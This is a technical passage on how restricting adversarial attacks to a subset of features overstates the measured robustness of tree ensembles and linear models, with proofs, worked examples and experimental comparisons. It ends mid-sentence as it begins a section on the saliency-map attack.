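The selection test also does not count timeouts. A shorter time limit can make a subset more likely to pass, because a search that stops early cannot report that no adversarial example exists. With a limit close to zero, almost every search would time out and the false negative rate would be almost zero. On vehicle, the false negative rate alone was below the tolerated 25%, but false negatives and timeouts together came to 32.7% of the inputs. Counting every attackable input that the pruned search fails on would fix this. The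 algorithm already has the necessary information, because it runs the full search after a timeout.

### What the test does not cover

The test checks whether the pruned search finds an adversarial example within the permitted distance, but not how far away the example is. On mnist, the permitted distance was 0.3, while the nearest adversarial examples for the XGBoost models were 0.006 away on average. A pruned search could return examples at almost 50 times that distance and still have no false negatives.

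The test also applies to only one distance. If the attack is exact and never times out, an input is a false negative at distance t when r(x) < t ≤ s(x), where r(x) is the minimal distance and s(x) is the minimal distance when only the free features can change. The false negative rate at t is therefore the gap at t between the robustness curves from the pruned search and the full search. This gap can be small at 0.3 but large at 0.01, where many inputs may have an adversarial example but none that the pruned search can reach. To report a whole curve, an evaluator would have to repeat the test at several distances.

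Even at the tested distance, the false negative rate is an average over inputs. Suppose that 10% of loan applicants are self-employed, and that every adversarial example for them changes a feature that matters to nobody else. That feature would probably rank low. If the search holds that feature fixed and misses the adversarial examples for all of these applicants but no others, the model will appear perfectly robust for the self-employed. The false negative rate will still be only 10%, and the subset will pass the test 98% of the time.

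The ranking can choose a poor combination of features because it counts each feature separately. Suppose that 40 of 100 adversarial examples change only feature A, 31 change B and C together, and 29 change only D. The two features with the highest counts are A and either B or C. If the evaluator lets the attack change only those two, it can find only the 40 examples that change A alone, whereas A and D would have allowed 69. The test can detect that such a subset misses too many adversarial examples, but the algorithm responds by adding features instead of looking for a better combination.

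A feature can also have a high count without being needed for the nearest adversarial example. Because veritas searches for the most confident error, its counts favour features that add confidence. The exact attack minimises the distance, but under the l-infinity norm it can make some unnecessary changes without increasing that distance. The algorithm counts these changes too, and it gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one.

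Later counts probably favour features that the algorithm has already selected. This is an inference from the published pseudocode, and Cascioli and colleagues don't report measuring the effect. From the second round on, the algorithm runs the pruned search first, which can change only free features. Fixed features can gain counts only when the pruned search fails and the algorithm runs the full search. If the pruned search succeeds on 70 of 100 inputs, a free feature can gain up to 100 counts in that round and a fixed feature at most 30.

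This bias may do little harm to the success rate, because the 30 inputs that went to the full search are the ones where the current subset failed, so their adversarial examples show which features are missing. The effect on distances is more worrying, because the algorithm records a success and skips the full search whenever the pruned search finds an example, even a distant one. A fixed feature that would have given a much nearer example then gains nothing in the ranking, however many inputs this happens to. Taking the counts only from full searches would remove the bias, but would require up to 100 full searches in every round.

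## Why the nearest adversarial example is lost and how much farther the next one can be

A restricted search can find an adversarial example for every input and still return distances that are far too large. The error depends on which features the attack can change, the norm and the model. It has no upper limit in a tree ensemble, and a short formula gives the exact factor for a linear model.

### Freeing more features never increases the distance

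Let r_S(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest adversarial example that changes only features in a set S, or infinity if none exists. If S contains every feature that the threat model lets the attacker change, r_S(x) is the minimal distance r(x).

Now enlarge S to a set T by freeing more features. Then

r_T(x) ≤ r_S(x).

This is because every example that changes only features in S also changes only features in T, so the search over T includes every candidate in the search over S.

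Each time the evaluator frees another feature, the restricted distance therefore falls or stays the same, until it reaches r(x). For an input that has an adversarial example, the error is zero exactly when some nearest adversarial example changes only free features:

- If there is such an example, the restricted search can reach it, so r_S(x) is at most r(x). It can't be less, so the two are equal.
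- If the two are equal, the example that the restricted search finds lies at the minimal distance. It is then a nearest adversarial example, and it changes only free features.

Restricting the attack doesn't increase the minimum distance if at least one of the nearest adversarial examples leaves the fixed features unchanged. Ties for nearest are common under l0, where every distance is a whole number.

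Strictly speaking, some inputs to a tree ensemble have no nearest adversarial example. If a feature has to fall below 0.60, there is always another value below 0.60 that is closer to it. Stepping a tiny fixed amount past the threshold solves this in practice.

### An example with three features

Take an ensemble of three trees that make one comparison each, and an input with A = B = C = 0.50.

| Feature | Threshold | Value below the threshold | Value otherwise | Distance from the input |
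|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +1 | −3 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.52 | +1 | −1 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.53 | +1 | −1 | 0.03 |

The total is +3, and the class flips when the total falls below zero. Raising B to 0.52 and C to 0.53 gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, at an l-infinity distance of 0.03. Raising A to 0.60 gives −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, at a distance of 0.10. Raising only B or only C lowers the total to +1.

| Free features | Nearest adversarial example | l-infinity distance |
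|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B = 0.52, C = 0.53 | 0.03 |
| B and C | B = 0.52, C = 0.53 | 0.03 |
| A and B, or A and C | A = 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A | A = 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B, or C | none | infinite |

An evaluator could easily end up with A as the only free feature, because A moves the total by 4 while B and C move it by 2 each. If most other inputs lie close to A's threshold, A will also have the highest count. Checking the fixed features one at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake, because freeing either B or C along with A leaves the distance at 0.10. The distance falls to 0.03 only when B and C are both freed along with A.

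Whether the evaluator notices the error depends on the allowed distance. At 0.12, the full search and the restricted search both find an adversarial example, so there is no false negative and adversarial accuracy is correct, but the restricted search overstates the distance by a factor of 3.3. At 0.05, the full search still finds the example that changes B and C, while the restricted search proves that no change to A within that distance flips the class, so the input becomes a false negative.

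The mixed search can measure robustness more accurately when the allowed distance is smaller. At an allowed distance of 0.12, it accepts the example that the pruned search finds at distance 0.10. At 0.05, the pruned search fails, so the mixed search runs the full search and returns the true distance of 0.03. Cascioli and colleagues therefore distinguish between using the mixed search to measure adversarial accuracy, which it leaves unchanged, and using it to measure empirical robustness, which it overestimates when the attack is exact.

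The norm matters as much as the allowed distance:

| Norm | Distance through B and C | Distance through A | Overestimate with only A free |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 2 | 1 | none |
| l1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | factor of 2 |
| l2 | 0.036 | 0.10 | factor of 2.8 |
| l-infinity | 0.03 | 0.10 | factor of 3.3 |

Under l0, the nearest example changes only A, so an attack restricted to A still measures the correct distance. Restricting the attack to B and C would double the measured l0 distance, although that subset is ideal under l-infinity. An evaluator who reports results under several norms therefore can't assume that one subset suits them all. Overestimation is most likely under l-infinity because the nearest example often requires changing several features at once, and fixing any of them rules it out.

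The trees place no limit on the ratio of the restricted distance to the minimal distance. If A's threshold were 0.95 instead of 0.60, the restricted distance would be 0.45, or 15 times the minimal distance. If A contributed −1 above its threshold instead of −3, no change to A would flip the class, and the restricted distance would be infinite.

The inequality concerns true minimal distances, so it may not hold for the distances that a heuristic attack returns. If Veritas searched for the most confident error within 0.12, it would cross all three thresholds and reach a total of −5 at a distance of at least 0.10. If it could change only B and C, it could stop at 0.03. The restriction would then bring its example nearer, an effect that Cascioli and colleagues observed with Veritas.

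### The exact factor for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and bases its decision on the sign of the total:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

To reverse the decision, an attack has to move the score by |f(x)|. How far it can move the score within a distance ε depends on the norm:

- Under l-infinity, every feature can move by ε, so the score can change by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.
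- Under l2, the best perturbation is proportional to the weights, and the score can change by ε times the square root of the sum of their squares.
- Under l1, the changes can add up to at most ε. Spending all of it on the feature with the largest absolute weight changes the score by ε times that weight.

In each case the limit is ε‖w‖_q, where q is the *dual* of the attack's norm p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of l-infinity is l1, the dual of l1 is l-infinity, and l2 is its own dual. The minimal distance is therefore

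r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

If only the features in S can change, only their weights, w_S, can move the score, so r_S(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w_S‖_q. Dividing one distance by the other gives the factor by which the restricted search overstates robustness:

r_S(x) / r(x) = ‖w‖_q / ‖w_S‖_q.

Suppose the weights are (4, 3, 2, 1), the first two features are free, and the score is 0.7.

| Norm of the attack | ‖w‖_q | ‖w_S‖_q | Minimal distance | Restricted distance | Overestimate |
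|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 10 | 7 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 43% |
| l2 | 5.48 | 5 | 0.128 | 0.140 | 9.5% |
| l1 | 4 | 4 | 0.175 | 0.175 | zero |

Under l-infinity, the full search lowers all four features by 0.07, which changes the score by 0.07 × 10 = 0.7. A search restricted to two features has to lower each by 0.10. Under l1, the nearest example changes only the first feature, which the restricted search can also change, so both searches find it.

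The score cancels out, so the overestimation factor is the same for every input. Under l-infinity, the factor is 1 divided by the free features' share of the total absolute weight (70% here). Under l2, it is 1 divided by the square root of their share of the squared weights (25/30 here). Under l1, it is the largest absolute weight divided by the largest absolute weight among the free features.

Restricting the search overestimates robustness more when a model spreads its weight evenly over many features. With d equal weights and m free features, the distance to the nearest adversarial example grows by a factor of (d/m)^(1/q). If 10% of the features are free, this factor is 10 under l-infinity, 3.16 under l2 and 1 under l1.

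This can make two equally robust models look different. Suppose one model has 100 weights of 1, while another has ten weights of 9 and ninety of 1/9. Both sets add up to 100, so if each model gives an input the same score, the two inputs have the same minimal l-infinity distance to an adversarial example. If the evaluator lets the attack change only the ten features with the largest weights in each model, the restricted search overstates that distance by a factor of 10 for the first model but only 1.11 for the second. The first model would therefore appear to be nine times as robust.

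The formula assumes that features can move as far as necessary, but real features often have limits, such as 0 and 1 for the brightness of a pixel. If an input to the even model has a score of 6 and every feature starts at 0.50, the full search needs to move each feature by 0.06. With only ten free features, each would have to move by 0.60, which would take it past the limit, so the restricted search would find no adversarial example at any distance.

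### Searching in random directions

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed an attack restricted to m randomly chosen directions in the d-dimensional input space. The attack can combine these directions in any proportions, and the combinations form an m-dimensional *subspace*. In an image, such a perturbation can alter every pixel, but only by mixing m random patterns.

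For linear models, they proved that the l2 distance grows by a factor of about √(d/m). If the model has L classes, S is the random subspace and δ is any positive number, then

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r(x) ≤ r_S(x) ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r(x)

with a probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)δ. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and δ but not on d, and they approach 1 as m grows. For ten classes, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the bounds work out at 0.92 and 1.09 times √(d/m), with a probability of at least 97.8%. For small m they are much looser.

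The proof uses the l2 formula from the linear model. The subspace captures only part of the weight vector, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example grows by a factor equal to the vector's full length divided by the length of that part. An m-dimensional random subspace captures about m/d of a vector's squared length, so the factor is about √(d/m).

Because of the square root, restricting an attack to 1% of the dimensions makes the nearest adversarial example only about ten times as far away. If the minimal distance is tiny, a change ten times as large may still be too small for a person to see. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with an image of about 150,000 numbers, allowing only changes made by combining the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. This subspace had 228 times fewer dimensions than the image, yet an imperceptible mixture of the words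 made the network label the image a pineapple. Restricting the attack to a single random direction multiplies the distance by about √d, or nearly 400 for such images, which helps explain why random noise rarely fools a network that is vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

For other models, the theorem requires the *decision boundary*, the surface where the model switches from one class to another, to be smooth and nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of a ball. At each point on the boundary, they take the largest ball that fits on either side and touches the boundary there, and they use the smallest radius across all points. With 1% of the dimensions and a large m, this radius has to be at least about 500 times the minimal distance. The restricted search's distance to the boundary then stays between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) · r(x) with high probability.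 Some such condition is necessary because the restricted search travels about ten times as far as the full search, and a curved boundary could bend away from it or towards it over that distance.

Curvature is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so the evidence that networks meet the condition is indirect. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where several classes meet. They also found that the average growth in distance for four image networks of the time was at most 10% above √(d/m).

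Tree ensembles don't meet the condition, because their boundaries have sharp corners. In the three-feature example, the nearest adversarial example lies at the corner where B reaches 0.52 and C reaches 0.53. No ball inside the flipped region can touch that corner, so the theorem places no limit on the overestimate.

The theorem also doesn't cover a random choice of features, even for a linear model. Suppose that one feature out of 100 has all the weight. A subspace built from ten random directions would capture part of that feature's effect, usually giving an l2 factor of around 3. Ten randomly chosen features would include it only 10% of the time, and the measured distance would then be exact. The rest of the time, there would be no adversarial example to find. The square-root rule is a reasonable guide to randomly chosen features only if many features share the weight.

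### Why well-chosen features do better

A random choice ignores what the model does with each feature. For the weights (4, 3, 2, 1), there are six ways to free two features, and the factor varies widely between them:

| Two free features | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two with the largest weights | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Average over all six pairs | 2.15 | 1.56 | 1.28 |
| The two with the smallest weights | 3.33 | 2.45 | 2.00 |

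In any linear model, the factor is at most (d/m)^(1/q) if the attack can change the m features with the largest absolute weights. This is because the top 10% of features by absolute weight, for example, always have at least 10% of the total absolute weight and of the total squared weight. The factors of 10, 3.16 and 1 for equal weights are therefore the largest possible for this choice of 10%, but a poor choice can give much larger factors.

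Choosing the features well matters even more in a tree ensemble, because an adversarial example may need a particular combination of them. Suppose every adversarial example for an input changes the same three of its 100 features. Ten features chosen at random will include all three less than once in a thousand attempts. If many other inputs have adversarial examples that change the same three, a few trial attacks are enough to identify those features.

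Counting changed features, as Cascioli and colleagues do, works for tree ensembles because an adversarial example can leave most features unchanged. The same counts would be useless for a linear model under l-infinity, where the nearest adversarial example moves every feature with a nonzero weight by the same amount. A feature with a weight of 0.001 would get the same count as one with a weight of 4, so an evaluator should rank a linear model's features by weight instead.

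### When the fixed features guarantee the prediction

Research on *formal explanations*, which are provable reasons for a model's decision, supplies the exact condition under which a restricted search fails. A set of features is *sufficient* for a prediction if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features do. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, limited this guarantee to inputs within a distance ε of the original. The fixed features are then sufficient if

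f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x that has the same fixed features as x.

The restricted search looks for an x′ that violates this statement, so an exact attack that runs to completion finds nothing within ε exactly when the fixed features are sufficient within ε. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey of the field, states the equivalence in terms of the free features: the restricted search space contains an adversarial example if and only if changing those features can change the prediction.

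The input is a false negative if the fixed features are sufficient within ε and it nevertheless has an adversarial example within that distance.

In the three-feature example, the smallest sufficient sets change with the allowed distance. Each set in the table is *minimal*, meaning no feature can be left out.

| Allowed l-infinity distance | Minimal sets that can flip the class | Minimal sufficient sets |
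|---|---|---|
| below 0.03 | none | the empty set |
| from 0.03 to just below 0.10 | {B, C} | {B}, {C} |
| 0.10 or more | {A}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} |

At 0.05, fixing either B or C makes the search fail, even if the other two features are free. At 0.12, the search succeeds with both B and C fixed, because A can still flip the class.

The last column follows from the middle one. Fixed features are sufficient exactly when they include at least one feature from every set that can flip the class. If they miss one of those sets entirely, the search can change the features in that set and flip the class. Huang and Marques-Silva proved this equivalence for any model, norm and distance.

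Their result extends *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), which set no limit on distance. That paper defined an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a prediction, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees a different one. Any explanation and any counterexample must contain different values for at least one feature, because otherwise a single input could match both and would need two different predictions.

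Ignatiev and colleagues illustrated this with a small neural network that told handwritten fives from sixes. They reduced the images to black and white pixels and fixed everything outside a patch of 20 pixels. For one image of a five, the network's output changed to six only if all 20 pixels were white. A restricted search that could change 19 of them would therefore fail if the remaining pixel was fixed at black.

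An example that changes so many features is easy to lose. Suppose all 20 pixels start out black and an evaluator fixes each one independently with a probability of 5%. The chance of fixing at least one, and so losing the only adversarial example, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that under l0, the minimal distance is the number of features in the smallest set that can flip the class. A restricted search finds this distance exactly if the features it can change include one such smallest set. Under the other norms, the number of features doesn't determine the distance.

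Increasing the allowed distance can make a sufficient set of features insufficient, but never the reverse. In a three-feature example from Huang and Marques-Silva, all the features have to stay fixed if the distance is unlimited, but fixing one is enough within an l1 distance of 1. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports the same effect on a heart-disease dataset. The sets needed to guarantee a prediction grew when the free features could take any value in the range of the training data, rather than moving by at most 0.1. They then contained an average of 53% to 61% of the features, depending on the algorithm.

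Huang and Marques-Silva use restricted searches to construct sufficient sets. Their basic algorithm starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each one, it runs an attack on the free features, and if the attack finds an adversarial example, it fixes the latest feature again. In the three-feature example at a distance of 0.05, the attack finds no adversarial example after the algorithm frees A and then B, but it finds one after the algorithm frees C, so the algorithm returns {C}. If it freed C first, it would return {B}.

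The algorithm treats a timeout as if the attack had found an adversarial example, and fixes the feature again. The final set may therefore be larger than necessary, but it is guaranteed to be sufficient. An evaluator who counts a timeout as evidence of robustness loses this guarantee.

Sufficient sets can be small. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) computed them for a network with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained on the 784-pixel digits. Over 100 test images, fixing an average of 71 pixels guaranteed the prediction even if all the others changed by up to 0.1. A restricted search could therefore have 91% of the pixels free and still find nothing. For tree ensembles, Cascioli and colleagues found most adversarial examples with less than a fifth of the features free on average. The models differ, so the two shares aren't directly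 comparable, but the share of free features is a poor guide to how much a restricted search will miss.

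## How large the overestimate was in experiments

In 2024, Cascioli and colleagues compared the distances from full and pruned searches on all ten of their datasets. For XGBoost models that classify handwritten digits, the exact attack found the nearest adversarial example at an average distance of 0.006 when it could change every pixel, and 0.021 when it could change only 8.8% of them. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, these distances are about 1.5 and 5.4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The pruned search made the models look 3.5 times as robust as they were. The adversarial examples from the two searches look very similar, so inspecting the images would not have exposed the error.

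### Distances from the exact attack

Each cell gives the average l-infinity distance found by the full search, then the average found by the pruned search. The number in brackets is the pruned distance divided by the full one. An asterisk means that the full search reached its six-hour limit before trying every input.

| Dataset | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 0.018 → 0.038 (2.1) | 0.102 → 0.113 (1.1) | 0.124 → 0.136 (1.1) |
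| fmnist | 0.034 → 0.056 (1.6) | 0.020 → 0.046 (2.3) | 0.295 → 0.309 (1.0) |
| higgs | 0.011 → 0.015 (1.4) | 0.016 → 0.016 (1.0) | 0.109 → 0.122 (1.1)* |
| miniboone | 0.001 → 0.001 (unclear)* | 0.001 → 0.001 (unclear)* | 0.025 → 0.048 (1.9) |
| mnist | 0.006 → 0.021 (3.5) | 0.006 → 0.023 (3.8) | 0.277 → 0.296 (1.1) |
| prostate | 0.020 → 0.037 (1.9) | 0.058 → 0.089 (1.5)* | 0.063 → 0.091 (1.4)* |
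| roadsafety | 0.005 → 0.014 (2.8) | 0.022 → 0.025 (1.1) | 0.092 → 0.075 (0.8) |
| sensorless | 0.006 → 0.008 (1.3) | 0.017 → 0.032 (1.9) | 0.051 → 0.077 (1.5) |
| vehicle | 0.017 → 0.045 (2.6) | 0.015 → 0.033 (2.2) | 0.149 → 0.165 (1.1) |
| webspam | 0.002 → 0.006 (3.0) | 0.003 → 0.006 (2.0) | 0.034 → 0.052 (1.5) |

Excluding the two unclear cases, a pruned search typically made ordinary ensembles look roughly twice as robust as they were, with a median factor of 2.1 for XGBoost and 1.9 for random forests. The median for GROOT forests was 1.1.

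The smallest distances are reported to only one significant digit, so the factors calculated from them are rough. For XGBoost on webspam, the full and pruned averages round to 0.002 and 0.006, so the factor could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3. On miniboone, both averages round to 0.001, which could hide a pruned average up to three times the full one. The factor for XGBoost on mnist is more precise, between 3.2 and 3.9.

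The results also varied across the five repetitions, mostly because of the pruned search. For XGBoost on mnist, the standard deviation was 0.001 for the full search and 0.007 for the pruned search. On vehicle, it was 0.001 and 0.013. The algorithm chooses a new subset of features in each repetition, so the size of the error probably depends a good deal on which features it chooses.

An earlier run gave similar factors on most datasets. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Cascioli and colleagues reported XGBoost distances of 0.008 for the full attack and 0.030 for the restricted one on mnist, 0.016 and 0.036 on covtype, and 0.011 and 0.015 on higgs. For random forests on mnist, the distance rose from 0.006 to 0.035, a factor of 5.8, although the algorithm freed about as many pixels as in the later run (11.1% against 10.5%). On miniboone, however, the full XGBoost distance was 0.023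 in the earlier version and 0.001 in the later one. The reason isn't clear, but the change is so large that any conclusion from miniboone alone is unsafe.

### Few misses, large errors

A pruned search with a low false negative rate could still greatly overestimate distances. The largest factor in the table, 3.8 for random forests on mnist, came from a search that found an adversarial example for 97.6% of the attackable inputs.

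| Ensemble and dataset | Free features | False negative rate | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, mnist | 10.5% | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| XGBoost, mnist | 8.8% | 4.0% | 3.5 |
| XGBoost, vehicle | 27.4% | 12.2% | 2.6 |
| XGBoost, covtype | 5.6% | 11.3% | 2.1 |
| XGBoost, sensorless | 33.8% | 7.0% | 1.3 |
| GROOT forest, covtype | 6.2% | 3.5% | 1.1 |

The selection test does not account for how far away an example is. For XGBoost and random forests on MNIST, the allowed distance was about 50 times the average minimal distance.

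The share of free features doesn't predict the factor well either. For XGBoost, subsets with fewer features tended to give larger factors, but the factor was still 2.6 on the vehicle dataset, where more than a quarter of the features were free. On covtype, with about three of 54 features free, the factor was 2.1 for XGBoost and 1.1 for both kinds of forest.

The mixed search hardly helped, because it fell back on the full search for only 10.5% of inputs across all the experiments. Its average for XGBoost was 0.020 on mnist and 0.038 on covtype, almost the same as with pruning alone.

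### Why the GROOT forests changed least

GROOT changes how a tree chooses its thresholds. An ordinary tree often picks the threshold with the lowest *Gini impurity*, a measure of how mixed the classes are on each side. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains that GROOT instead scores each threshold by its worst-case impurity, which is the impurity after an attacker who can move every training point by up to a chosen amount ε has made the most damaging moves.

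Suppose ε is 0.3 and a candidate threshold lies at 0.5. An attacker could move any training point between 0.2 and 0.8 to either side, so the threshold scores well only if most points lie outside that range. The attacker then has to move a typical input by at least 0.3 to cross the threshold.

Cascioli and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for both image datasets, and the average minimal distances there were 0.277 and 0.295. This may explain why fixing pixels made so little difference. If nearly every useful threshold is about 0.3 away, an attack that can't change the best pixels can change others by about the same amount. Under the l-infinity norm, it can also change more pixels without increasing the distance. In an ordinary forest, some thresholds are very close to the input and others are far away, so losing the close ones increases the distance more. This explanation fits the averages, but nobody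 has tested it on individual inputs.

The maximum allowed distance also limited how large the overestimate could be for the GROOT forests. On mnist, this maximum was 0.4, so no search could return an average distance above 0.4, which is 1.4 times the true average. For XGBoost, the same kind of limit would have allowed a factor of 50.

On mnist, pruning increased the average by 0.015 for XGBoost, 0.017 for random forests and 0.019 for GROOT forests. These increases are similar, but the GROOT factor is small because 0.019 is a small fraction of the GROOT average of 0.277.

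### What happens to comparisons between models

The pruned search overstated robustness by different factors for different models, so it also changed how the models compared. This table shows the average distance for the first model divided by that for the second.

| Dataset | Models compared | Full search | Pruned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist | GROOT forest and random forest | 46 | 13 |
| fmnist | GROOT forest and random forest | 15 | 6.7 |
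| roadsafety | Random forest and XGBoost | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| webspam | Random forest and XGBoost | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| sensorless | Random forest and XGBoost | 2.8 | 4.0 |

On mnist, robust training with GROOT made the forest's nearest adversarial example about 46 times as far away. The pruned search gave a factor of only 13, so it understated the benefit of the defense even though it overstated the robustness of both models. In 2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found GROOT forests among the best defenses for the training time they need.

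Pruning can erase small differences between models. On webspam, the average distance was 0.003 for the random forest and 0.002 for XGBoost, but the pruned search gave 0.006 for both. The original gap may have been tiny, since 0.0026 and 0.0024 would also round to 0.003 and 0.002. Rounding cannot explain the change on roadsafety, where the ratio of the random forest's distance to XGBoost's fell from 4.4 to 1.8 because pruning nearly tripled XGBoost's distance and increased the forest's by only 14%.

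Pruning can also exaggerate a difference, as it did on the sensorless dataset. An evaluator who sees only the pruned results cannot tell which of these has happened.

Pruning preserved the order of the models better than the size of the gaps between them. Comparing three kinds of ensemble two at a time on ten datasets gives 30 pairs, and pruning never made the less robust kind look more robust. It turned one difference into a tie, on webspam, and one tie into a small difference, on mnist. However, most of these pairs were far apart in true robustness. Two defenses whose true distances differ by 10% or 20% would be a much harder test, because the factors in the table vary by more than that.

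The compared models also differ in size, since the forests had 25 trees here and the XGBoost models had 50. The GROOT forests could be less accurate than the ordinary ones, since the experimenters chose the largest ε that kept at least 90% of the random forest's accuracy.

The allowed distance also differed between models. On covtype, it was 0.1 for XGBoost, 0.3 for random forests and 0.4 for GROOT forests. An input whose nearest adversarial example is 0.2 away would count towards the average for either type of forest, but for XGBoost the search would find none within the limit. This had little effect on the exact full search, which could attack at least 97% of the inputs in all but one combination.

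### An average that fell when it should have risen

The exception is the GROOT forest on roadsafety, where the exact attack returned an average distance of 0.092 with the full search and 0.075 with the pruned search. An exact search over fewer features can never find a nearer example for any input, so this result is impossible if both averages cover the same inputs.

This is probably because the two averages cover different inputs. A search that finds no adversarial example yields no distance, so each average probably includes only the inputs on which that search succeeded, though the paper doesn't state this. Here the pruned search succeeded on 81.3% of the attackable inputs. If it failed mainly on inputs whose nearest adversarial example was far away, its average left out the largest distances.

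For example, suppose three inputs have minimal distances of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.18, which average 0.08. A pruned search finds adversarial examples at 0.03 and 0.05 for the first two inputs and none for the third. The search did worse on every input, but the examples it found have an average distance of 0.04, half the true average.

The mixed search provides a check because it finds an adversarial example whenever the full search does, so both averages cover the same inputs. For the GROOT forest on roadsafety, both averages were 0.092. Across all 30 combinations with the exact attack, the mixed average was never below the full one, as the theory requires.

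These numbers also give an estimate for the inputs that the pruned search missed. If 81.3% of the attackable inputs average 0.075 and all of them together average 0.092 under the mixed search, the remaining 18.7% must average

(0.092 − 0.813 × 0.075) / 0.187 ≈ 0.17.

This is more than twice the average for the others and just within the allowed distance of 0.2, which fits the explanation. Because the mixed and full averages agree, the pruned search must also have returned nearly the true distance wherever it succeeded. Skipped inputs and timeouts cannot explain the anomaly, because this combination had no skipped inputs and its pruned search never timed out.

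Even the average distance of 0.092 understates the forest's robustness, because it apparently leaves out the inputs that had no adversarial example within 0.2, about 19% of the total. Counting each of them at 0.2, the least their distance could be, would raise the average to about 0.11.

The same effect can hide an overestimate without producing an impossible result. For random forests on higgs, the full and pruned searches both averaged 0.016, but the pruned average covers only the 73.0% of attackable inputs on which that search succeeded. The mixed search averaged 0.019, 0.003 more than the full search, so the pruned search must have added an average of about 0.004 on the inputs where it succeeded. The true average on those inputs was therefore about 0.012, and the pruned search overstated it by roughly a third. Because the reported averages are rounded, the overestimate could be anywhere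 from about 20% to 50%.

Separately, the full search ran out of its six hours in five of the 30 combinations with the exact attack, leaving between 17% and 64% of the inputs untried, while the pruned search tried them all. This probably did less harm than dropping failures. The 10,000 inputs were a random sample, so the untried ones should be no easier or harder than the rest, and even in the worst case the full search tried more than 3,500 inputs per repetition. Its average is less precise in these five combinations, but there is no obvious reason for it to be too high or too low.

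### Why pruning lowered the distances from Veritas

With veritas, pruning reduced the average distance in all 30 combinations. The reduction was 2% to 15% on nine of the datasets and 38% to 57% on miniboone. This table shows five of the XGBoost results, with the exact attack's full search for comparison.

| Dataset | Allowed distance | Veritas, full | Veritas, pruned | Exact attack, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
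| covtype | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| higgs | 0.08 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.011 |
| miniboone | 0.08 | 0.060 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| mnist | 0.30 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.006 |
| webspam | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

Dropped inputs can't be the main cause this time, because the mixed search also found shorter distances than the full search in every combination. On miniboone, the mixed search's average distance was 0.029.

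This happened because veritas searched for the most confident error within the limit, however far it was from the original input. If moving one more feature by 0.079 makes the wrong answer slightly more confident, veritas moves it, and under the l-infinity norm that single change makes the distance at least 0.079. The more features veritas can change, the more likely it is that one of them has a threshold near the limit that raises confidence when crossed. If k such thresholds are placed uniformly at random between zero and the limit, the farthest is on average at k/(k + 1) of the limit, which is 75% for three thresholds and 98% for fifty. Fixing features removes some of these thresholds.

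Pruning did affect how confident the model was in its errors. The XGBoost model's predicted probability differed between the adversarial examples from the pruned and full searches by an average of 0.246 on miniboone and 0.274 on webspam. Since the full search maximises confidence, its examples should produce the more confident errors.

The pruned distance is the better estimate of robustness here because it is the lower of two upper bounds, but it is still a very poor one. On miniboone, the pruned distance of 0.026 is at least 17 times the exact attack's average, even allowing for rounding. The large fall from pruning may not be typical even for that dataset, since in the February 2024 version pruning lowered the veritas distance there only from 0.077 to 0.075.

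Distances this close to the maximum allowed mostly reflect that maximum. On mnist, the average distance veritas found was 0.397 for the GROOT forest and 0.289 for XGBoost, a ratio of 1.4. The maximums were 0.4 and 0.3, a ratio of 1.3. With the exact attack, the distance for GROOT was 46 times that for XGBoost, although the GROOT forests it was run on had half as many trees. Someone who mistook the veritas distances for minimal ones would conclude that robust training had achieved almost nothing.

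Veritas can also find the nearest example if the evaluator repeats the search, halving the remaining interval each time. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* describes an earlier verifier that does this in ten steps. Starting from 0.08, ten halvings would locate the minimal distance to within 0.0001. If every search ran to completion, fixing features could only increase the distance or leave it unchanged, as with the exact attack.

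## Other attacks that narrow the search, on trees, images and text

An attack can narrow its search in three common ways. It can hold some features constant, but then it can't find an adversarial example that requires changing one of them, however long it runs. It can leave every feature free but consider only a few moves from each candidate. Such an attack could in principle reach any example, but it may get stuck on the way. It can also choose an order for the features at the start and never revise it, but then it may use up its allowed changes on poor choices before it gets to better ones.

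### Adding pixels two at a time

The goal of an l0 attack is to change as few pixels as possible, so most of the problem is choosing which ones. A digit image with 784 pixels has about 10³³ sets of 16 pixels, so attacks build the set step by step.

The saliency-map attack, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, starts with an unchanged image and adds pixels in pairs. It aims for one particular wrong class, the target:

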